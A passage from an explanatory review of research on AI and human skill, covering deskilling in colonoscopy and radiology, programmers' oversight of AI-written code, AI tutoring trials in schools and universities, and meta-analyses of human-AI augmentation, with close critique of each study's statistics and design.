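Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time understood their code better than those who accepted them automatically, scoring 78 per cent on the questions compared with 62 per cent. But the groups had only seven and six people, and the first group had also done better on a test of web programming beforehand.

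### Finding planted errors

A more direct way to measure oversight is to give people faulty code and see which errors they catch. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig did this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person solved one small Java task alone, solved another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task.

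| Code that participants checked | Errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

Participants were slower at finding errors in code they had written with AI than in code they had written alone, though the difference was only just significant (P = 0.043). They were much better at checking the code they had written with AI than at checking unfamiliar code. Writing with the chatbot took about 10 minutes less on average, and checking the result took only 30 seconds more. The programs were very short, though, and people found many of the errors by remembering what the code had looked like. In a large system that someone else wrote months ago, a checker would have to rely more on general skill.

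### Which skills oversight needs

Some evidence suggests that checking code line by line is becoming less important. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents mainly by giving instructions, approving plans and validating results. It also cites a programmer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to 10,000 to 20,000, far too much to read closely.

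In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users whom an AI classifier rated as novices at the task reached a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above. Working in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. An accountant who knows exactly what a script should calculate may supervise the agent well without being able to write the script.

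This weakens the case for teaching every supervisor to debug, but not the case that supervisors need some kind of skill. The classifiers judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. The measure of success also relied on signs such as passing tests or a satisfied user, and code can pass its tests and still contain a serious fault. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers working with an agent. One developer passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites research showing that developers can struggle to tell correct AI output from incorrect while remaining confident in their judgement. Such developers would not know when to ask for help, and their satisfaction would be poor evidence that the code was safe.

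## Colonoscopy in Poland: do experts lose a skill they already had?

The programmers in the Trio trial had no skill with the library to lose. The best-known study of deskilling in medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), concerns doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It reports that after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system, these doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it.

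### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. Adenomas, which are growths on the lining, can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents this. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients has a rate of 25 per cent.

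When doctors have higher rates, fewer of their patients later develop bowel cancer or die of it. A letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. An AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen could raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas, without making the inspection more thorough. No randomised trial has yet shown that such systems reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The link between the rate and later cancer is better established for examinations without AI, which are the ones that matter for deskilling.

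### A fall of six points

The clinics introduced the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, it switched on or off automatically on randomly scheduled dates. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

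| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it fell because the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, then in about one patient in 17 they found none where they would have found at least one a few months earlier.

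The researchers also report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.69. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Before the AI arrived, doctors found something in 226 examinations and nothing in 569, so the odds were 0.40. Afterwards they found something in 145 and nothing in 503, so the odds were 0.29. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives a ratio of 0.73, which becomes 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) after adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, and for differences between doctors. Starting from a detection rate of 28.4 per cent, an odds ratio of 0.69 gives a rate of about 21.5 per cent, which is a relative fall of about a quarter, not 31 per cent.

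### Worse doctors or different patients?

The random schedule made patients on AI-on and AI-off days comparable with each other, but not with patients from before the AI arrived. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. As with any before-and-after design, something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists who had other reasons for a colonoscopy, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors might have found less because they were tired or hurried. This is possible, but the study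 did not count screening examinations, so the doctors may have replaced those with other examinations rather than done more overall. Data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel would have helped, but the researchers had none.

The suspension may also have changed which patients came. Those examined afterwards were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The adjustment accounted for sex and, roughly, for age, which it divided only at 60. It could not adjust well for patients' reasons for coming, which were unknown for more than a third of them.

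An earlier randomised trial found that this AI system raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms. If the doctors and patients had been the same as before, the detection rate on AI-on days should have been about 34 per cent, but it was 25.3 per cent. A 20 per cent gain on the new unassisted rate of 22.4 per cent would give about 27 per cent, which is much closer. The AI therefore seems to have given roughly its usual help, but on top of a lower unassisted rate. That rate could have fallen because the doctors had become less capable or because the patients had fewer adenomas, and both explanations fit these figures equally well.

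The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the 14 men, whose change could easily be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two thirds of the overall fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so something particular to a few doctors or clinics may have mattered. Detection fell at all four clinics, but most at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

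*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, in line with the detection rate, though the margin of error just includes zero. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did stay level, but doctors found only about 90 in the whole study, too few to rule out a drop of a fifth.

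### Lost ability or changed habits

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly think that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps. Patients examined without AI are no better off if the cause is habit, but a habit should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

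In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less and attend more to other things, such as exposing the whole lining. They write that the Polish study shows this already happening, but it doesn't, because nobody recorded what the doctors were attending to. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work with the AI off.

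In their published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) similarly treats evidence from single before-and-after studies as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

### Studies from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had each doctor work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

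| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Given their starting rate, that interval corresponds to final rates of about 23 to 31 per cent, so the trial makes a large loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

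Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether and had time to recover. The experienced Norwegians may also have had less reason to rely on the AI, since it did not help them even while it was on. If AI makes doctors careless mainly about very small growths, a count that starts at 5 millimetres would miss the effect.

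Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one Japanese hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand continued to improve. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, while noting that the team included developers of the AI system. "Robust" is too strong, because doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI to show whether they would have improved more without it.

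The Japanese results also raise doubts about the detection rate itself. The letter to *Endoscopy* reports that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, so more of the seriously ill patients may have gone to the rooms without AI.

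Press coverage has been less cautious than the researchers. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report for *Nature*, presents the Polish study as showing how quickly AI can erode skills and does not mention the Norwegian trial, published two weeks earlier. Mori told Lenharo that more studies are needed. The report also describes accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time it was taken away. Their case is closer to lost ability than anything a three-month study of colonoscopy could show.

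### The same scans, read three times

In a radiology study that avoids the problem of changing patients, three senior radiologists reread 980 chest scans that they had first reported before they ever used AI (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025, *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*). They had originally reported at least one nodule (a small spot on the lung) in 37.8 per cent of the scans. When they reread the scans without AI after about 26 months of routine use, they reported nodules in 26.5 per cent. After three more months without AI, the figure was 43.2 per cent.

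This fits a temporary dip, and most of the change was in nodules of 5 millimetres or less. But the first readings were part of ordinary clinical work, while the later two were research exercises using the images alone, so the first drop may partly reflect the change of setting. The last two readings took place under the same conditions, which makes the recovery more convincing, although the radiologists may have remembered some scans or looked harder the third time. Nobody established which nodules were really there, so reporting more of them could mean better detection or more false alarms.

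### Never acquiring the skill

*Never-skilling* means failing to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with distinguishing this from deskilling. They also describe a third risk, *mis-skilling*, in which people learn bad judgement from an AI's mistakes. The Polish study provides no evidence about never-skilling, because all 19 doctors had finished their training long before. The Trio trial comes closer to testing it, but lasted less than an hour.

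To detect deskilling, researchers can compare a doctor's performance with that doctor's earlier performance. Trainees are expected to perform poorly at first, so to detect never-skilling, researchers need a second group that trains without AI, as in the basic trial.

There is little direct evidence on medical trainees. The less experienced Norwegians had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners. Their rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, which looks like learning, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the group's average. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). These doctors had also gained well over a year of experience by then, so they might have been expected to improve anyway. The trial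 can't show whether the AI held them back, because it had no comparison group that trained without AI.

*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports a pilot of ultrasound training in which junior radiologists taught with AI caught 86 to 90 per cent of abnormal cases, compared with 77 to 83 per cent for those taught without it. The paper attributes the better results to the system's "assistance", so they are evidence of learning only if the radiologists took the exams without the system. *Upskilling or deskilling*, a study of eight radiology residents, found fewer errors on chest X-rays when AI was available, which is augmentation rather than learning.

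Never learning a skill is a problem only if doctors will still need it. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. In colonoscopy, doctors still need skills that AI does not replace. The gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, point out that current systems don't warn a doctor who has failed to expose part of the lining or has pulled the camera out too fast. They want trainees to have regular sessions with the AI off.

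### A trial that could settle it

To measure deskilling, researchers would have to randomise when doctors first get the AI, by giving it to some at once and the same AI to others a year later. The Polish clinics already had randomly scheduled days without AI, but comparing those days with AI days only measures how much the AI helps doctors who use it regularly, because every doctor in the comparison has been exposed to it.

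Both groups would do some examinations without AI throughout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unassisted detection fell from 28 to 22 per cent among doctors with the AI, and from 28 to 25 per cent among those still waiting for it. The 3-point fall in the waiting group would reflect changes in patients, season and workload, and the AI would account for the other 3 points of the fall in the first group. The researchers could then withdraw the AI for several months and keep measuring, to see whether the loss faded. They could also have all the doctors look for growths in the same recorded examinations at each stage, which would show whether their ability to spot growths had changed, even if the mix of patients had changed too.

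Budzyń and colleagues suggest a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. This design needs fewer doctors, but if the loss of skill lasts, doctors who had AI first will carry it into their AI-free period, which will hide part of the effect.

Either trial would have to be large. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 820 unassisted examinations per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Detecting a fall half that size takes about 3,400 per group. Both figures are for independent examinations, but results from the same doctor tend to be similar, so a trial would need many more doctors than the 19 in Poland or the 13 in Norway.

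## AI tutors over a term or longer: use, displaced study and grades

The colonoscopy studies followed doctors through months of ordinary work, but many trials of AI tutoring last an hour or a few lessons. Students in a short trial use the tool because the session requires it. Over a term, they can ignore it, and any time they spend on it replaces something else, such as reading or asking a teacher. Longer trials can show how much students use a tutor, what study it displaces and whether results on ordinary exams change.

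### Being offered a tool and using it

Students may use a tutor far less than its designers expect. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts, where children were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Support from a human tutor added only one to four minutes, according to *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, an article on Stanford's website. Carly Robinson, who led the study, said low use became a key finding, though the researchers had not set out to test whether children with access would use the tutor.

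The effect of being offered a tool is an average over everyone with access, including those who never use it, as in Contractor and Reyes's trial. Researchers call this the *intention-to-treat* effect. The effect of using the tool is usually larger, because non-users dilute the first figure. With random assignment, and if nobody in the comparison group has the tool, researchers can estimate it by division:

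effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ share of the offered group who used the tool

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school offers a tutor to 100 pupils chosen at random and 40 of them use it. All 100 pupils later average 52 points on a test, and a comparison group averages 50. The offer raised scores by an average of 2 points. If the offer changed nothing for the 60 pupils who didn't use the tutor, the 40 users gained an average of 5 points.

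Comparing users directly with non-users can give a very different answer. Suppose the 40 users are keen pupils who average 64 with the tutor and would have averaged 59 without it, while the 60 non-users average 44. The gap between the groups is 20 points, but 15 of those points would exist without the tutor.

The division is valid only if the offer has no effect on pupils who don't use the tool. It would be invalid if, for example, a teacher set the whole class less homework because they had been offered an AI tutor. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor mostly needs to know the effect of the offer, since many of its own pupils probably won't use the tutor either.

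### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is an AI tutor that guides students and withholds answers. It belongs to Khan Academy, a nonprofit that runs a website of lessons and exercises. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years.

The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before, with teacher-led work, worksheets and, in most schools, other practice software without an AI tutor. Attendance was 94 per cent in both groups, so the programme replaced other remedial work rather than adding to it.

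Students who caught up left the remedial sessions, and by the last term 40 per cent of those in the analysis had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis. If the programme worked, it would have helped more students catch up and leave, so excluding them would have made it look less effective.

#### How much students used the tutor

Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. For the second year, the researchers matched Khanmigo messages with exercise records for 563 students. Of these students, 96 per cent had messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

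| Messages that students sent to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Bare answers are hard to interpret because a question such as "How many sides does it have?" needs only a one-word reply. These students may have been responding as Khanmigo's prompts required. Even so, students averaged only about 24 messages containing questions or steps of reasoning over the whole school year.

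Part of the problem may be that students had to start the conversation. In the supervised British trial, by contrast, the website opened a chat after a student made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told the education news site Chalkbeat that the findings had drawn attention to "how much motivation matters".

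#### Test results

The main outcome was the score on MAP, a standardised mathematics test that the district gives all students three times a year. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Effect on MAP scores | Estimate (SD) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, first year | 0.020 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Offer, second year | 0.084 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Offer, per school year, both years combined | 0.062 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
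| Taking part for the full second year | 0.142 | 0.01 to 0.28 |

An effect of 0.062 SD would move an average student from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The evidence for any gain is borderline. Measured term by term, the gain was 1.3 national percentile ranks (P = 0.039), but a method better suited to a trial with only 53 randomised groups gives P = 0.051. Results look better in the second year, when students practised more, but the difference in results could easily be due to chance.

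In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan writes that 0.14 SD is the number to "anchor on". This is the offer effect of 0.084 SD divided by roughly 0.6, the share of students in the chosen grades who were still in the remedial sessions during the second year. The calculation assumes that students who had left the sessions no longer benefited from them. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high.

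"Taking part" here also means attending the sessions, whether or not a student ever wrote to Khanmigo. The figure is an estimate for a practice programme that included an AI tutor, so we can infer little from it about what the tutor contributed.

#### Did the AI add anything?

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that the Tennessee trial found no extra benefit from the AI beyond Khan Academy practice alone. That is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but the trial didn't test it directly, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The comparison comes from a separate, non-randomised study of the same website, which estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice, rising to 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. The trial's result works out to 0.0072 SD per hour, with a margin of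 error from just below zero to about 0.015. That range is too wide to show whether the AI added nothing or doubled the benefit of an hour's practice.

Other clues suggest that practice helped students more than conversation did. Among students in the chosen grades, those who mastered more skills per week made more progress, but those who chatted more did no better once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for mastery. Students chose how much to practise and chat, so this is only an association. The low use of the tutor is stronger evidence, since a tutor can't do much for students who rarely write to it.

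The researchers had registered Tennessee's annual state test as an equally important outcome, but its results were not yet available. They will be a useful check because Khan Academy uses students' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may have suited MAP especially well. At about $15 per student per year, even a gain of 0.06 SD could be good value, but a school would be paying mainly for organised practice.

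### An AI assistant at the University of Maryland

The Tennessee students did slightly better, if anything. At the University of Maryland, students whose instructors added an AI assistant to their courses got lower grades. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university had developed the assistant and that its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it before it was offered to all 40,000 students. Rice also co-wrote the paper on the study. The usual worry about developers testing their own tools applies less here, because a university has little reason to want bad news about its own product.

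*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial in the autumn of 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from English to biology. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add an AI assistant. Fifteen of the 30 did. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor selected. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act as a tutor.

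| Outcome | Difference with the AI assistant (SD) |
|---|---|
| Final grade, sections of the same course | −0.37 |
| Final grade, all courses | −0.29 (P below 0.10) |
| Page views on the course website, same course | −0.37 |
| Days active on the website, same course | −0.51 |
| Participation in online activities, same course | −0.90 |

Participation here covers discussion posts, assignment submissions and quizzes. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend university, though the researchers found little evidence of differences between other groups. The assistant did not clearly raise scores even on assisted homework, whereas the Turkish students scored higher during practice.

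*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, working paper, October 2026) suggests that the assistant may have displaced existing learning activities. This differs from cognitive offloading, because a student who asks the assistant to explain a lecture may think hard about the explanation and still learn less overall if she then skips the discussion and the practice quiz. Students' requests are consistent with displacement but do not establish it. About 74 per cent sought information, explanations or solutions, 11 per cent concerned practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 per cent asked for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions.

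#### Thirty instructors

The trial is less precise than its number of students suggests. The researchers assigned instructors to groups, rather than individual students. As in the Turkish classes, students who share an instructor provide less information than independent students would. If an unusually strict marker is assigned to the AI group, every student in that class gets a lower grade.

Statisticians allow for this with the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per instructor and ρ is the share of variation in grades that comes from differences between instructors. The trial had about 79 students per instructor. If ρ were 0.1, an invented but plausible value, the formula would give about 8.8, and the 2,379 students would provide only as much information as about 270 students assigned individually.

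This is why a difference as large as 0.29 SD is significant only at the lenient threshold of P < 0.10. Comparing sections of the same course gives clearer evidence, since it removes differences between subjects such as biology and English. But that comparison leaves out instructors who had no counterpart teaching the same course, so it relies on fewer than 30 instructors. A few unusual ones could have shifted the result a good deal.

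In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), a professor of education, calls the study important and the kind of work that education badly needs, although his title questions its main finding. He points out that instructors everywhere are trying out AI in their own courses, but that their findings are hard to generalise because their choices are related to who they are, where they work and what they teach. Random assignment addresses this problem, but it balances such differences only on average, and some are likely to remain with 15 instructors in each group.

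#### What grades and clicks measure

Grades depend on the instructor's judgement, and the instructors in this trial knew which group they were in. An instructor who had just added an AI assistant might have set harder assignments or marked polished work with more suspicion, lowering grades even if students had learned just as much. An instructor who marks on a curve gives about the same average grade however much the class learns, which would hide a real effect. The Turkish researchers avoided both problems by having outside graders mark a common exam without knowing who had used AI. Sections of the same course could use the same method.

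Grades may also include marks for taking part. If so, a student who skips the weekly quiz loses marks even if she knows the material, so the fall in grades partly counts the fall in participation a second time.

The counts of online activity are also hard to interpret. A student who asks the assistant when an essay is due no longer needs to open the course page, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues accept that some of the drop in page views is harmless. Fewer submissions and quizzes are more worrying, but a drop of 0.90 SD would put the average student with the assistant at about the 18th percentile of the comparison group. That seems too large a drop for students' choices alone to explain. Instructors decide how many quizzes and discussions a course has. If instructors with the assistant set fewer of them, or if chance put more of the instructors who set quizzes in the comparison group, recorded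 participation would be lower with the assistant even if no student became less diligent.

Dividing the Maryland results by the share of students who used the assistant wouldn't reliably estimate its effect on those students, because non-users were also affected if instructors changed their courses. Students in the comparison courses could presumably use ChatGPT too, so the trial measures the effect of an instructor adding this assistant, not the effect of using AI at all.

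Smaller trials of similar tools have not found the same harm. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested an assistant that drew on course materials in an introductory marketing course and found no significant differences in performance, interest or confidence. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke tested directly for displaced study by having 334 university students prepare for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Those with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher and put no less effort into reading. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. But these students had a set period of study and an exam to prepare for, whereas over a semester students can stop studying once they feel they have understood the material.

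### Goblins in Arizona

Liu also led a study of Goblins, a website where an AI tutor helps students with mathematics problems through text, speech and drawings on a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in the 2025–26 school year, and their teachers chose which problems to assign to which students. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end mathematics test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

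This analysis compares users with non-users, without random assignment. Barshay warns that heavier users may have been more motivated and might have scored higher anyway. Their teachers may also have differed. Teachers set the problems, so a student who did two every week probably had a teacher who set them every week, checked them and perhaps taught well in other ways.

The size of the result also suggests that something besides the tutor contributed to it. According to Goblins, two problems take about five minutes, so the minimum of 50 problems a year takes about two hours. Even if the typical student in this group did twice that, a gain of 0.11 SD would be about 0.026 SD per hour, more than three times the gain per hour of practice in the Tennessee trial. Motivated students and organised teachers are a simpler explanation for much of the difference, although a conversational tutor that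 students like may be better than Khanmigo.

The company describes the result less carefully, saying that two problems a week are as powerful as moving from a mediocre teacher to the best in the district, which it puts at about 0.24 SD. That is more than twice the difference Barshay reports, and the company treats an association as an effect.

The findings on use are more informative. Half the students did at least two problems a week, but only 6 per cent met the more usual standard of half an hour a week. Some users had disabilities or were still learning English, and it is often hard to interest such students in practice software. Liu thinks it helped that they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher.

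Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equated 0.11 SD to about three extra months of learning. Such conversions vary widely. The Hechinger Report describes the gain of only 0.15 SD in the Taipei trial of personalised practice as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling. Comparing the two effects in SD is safer.

Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial of Goblins. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), it also promises to publish a synopsis of every evaluation it commissioned that year, including those with disappointing results. Publishing only the favourable studies would give schools too positive an impression, even if every trial were well run.

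### Results with the AI and after its removal

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of causal evidence, for Stanford's AI Hub for Education. It covers 52 papers, up from 20 in March. Forty-two concern tools for students, but most of the new studies took place in universities rather than schools.

The March edition reported that some tools improved students' work while the students had access to them, with mixed effects afterwards. The new papers include several more cases of that pattern. In one, 22 programmers did better on tasks when they used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but not when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later. In another, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave students nearly twice as much feedback. The students' revised work scored higher, but their scores on a later test were not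 significantly better.

In other studies, students kept their gains after they stopped using the AI. In one, 58 American high-school students learned some neuroscience from either an ordinary digital textbook or an AI version with quizzes and feedback. Those who used the AI version did better on a test immediately afterwards and again three to seven days later.

In their review, Walker and colleagues attribute part of the variation to how students use AI. Results are better when students use it to understand material than when they have it do their work, although neither kind of use helps consistently. The Turkish and Brazilian trials fit this pattern, but students in many studies chose how to use the tool, so the reviewers do not treat the pattern as proof. Withholding answers does not always help either. In a trial of 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct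 answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints.

The review describes the studies without pooling their results, so a trial with 22 people gets about as much attention as one with hundreds. Most of the papers are preprints, and the language model that did the first round of screening could have discarded relevant studies before a person saw them.

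Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI tutors produce long-term gains. In the studies where gains persisted, the follow-up tests came within about a week. Barcaui tested after about 45 days and found a loss. The review stops at June 2026, before the Tennessee and Maryland papers appeared, but neither paper fills this gap. Final grades at Maryland may mix work students did with and without AI. In Tennessee, the first year's programme had no detectable effect on scores the following autumn, but the gain that year was too small for the trial to show whether it lasted over the summer.

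## Call centres and consulting: augmentation with and without lasting skill

Schools want students to manage without an AI tutor eventually, but an employer may be satisfied with augmentation, meaning that staff do better work while using AI. Two workplace studies also examined what people could do once they no longer had the AI. Call-centre agents seemed to keep some of their improvement, but management consultants who had used ChatGPT for technical tasks answered related questions no better than colleagues who had worked without it.

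### Two standards for augmentation

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines "human augmentation" as a person doing better with AI than without it. A stricter standard, "human-AI synergy", requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. The paper also describes an experiment in which the same set-up gave different results across several tasks.

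| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

People were much better at spotting fake reviews with the AI's help, but the AI working alone was more accurate than people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

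Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used systems older than today's chatbots. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (0.07 to 0.39).

The same researchers published a new analysis in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone (0.45 to 0.61), but 0.35 SD worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons,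 because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The analysis included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the AI models studied are probably out of date.

As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, which may make the stricter standard harder to meet. In the 2024 analysis, the person and AI together outperformed both working alone by 0.46 SD when the person was better alone, but did 0.54 SD worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

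AI assistance can fail to meet even the weaker standard. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, AI improved performance on some consulting tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. Tsipursky notes that people with AI were less likely to solve a problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities.

### A call centre with a new assistant

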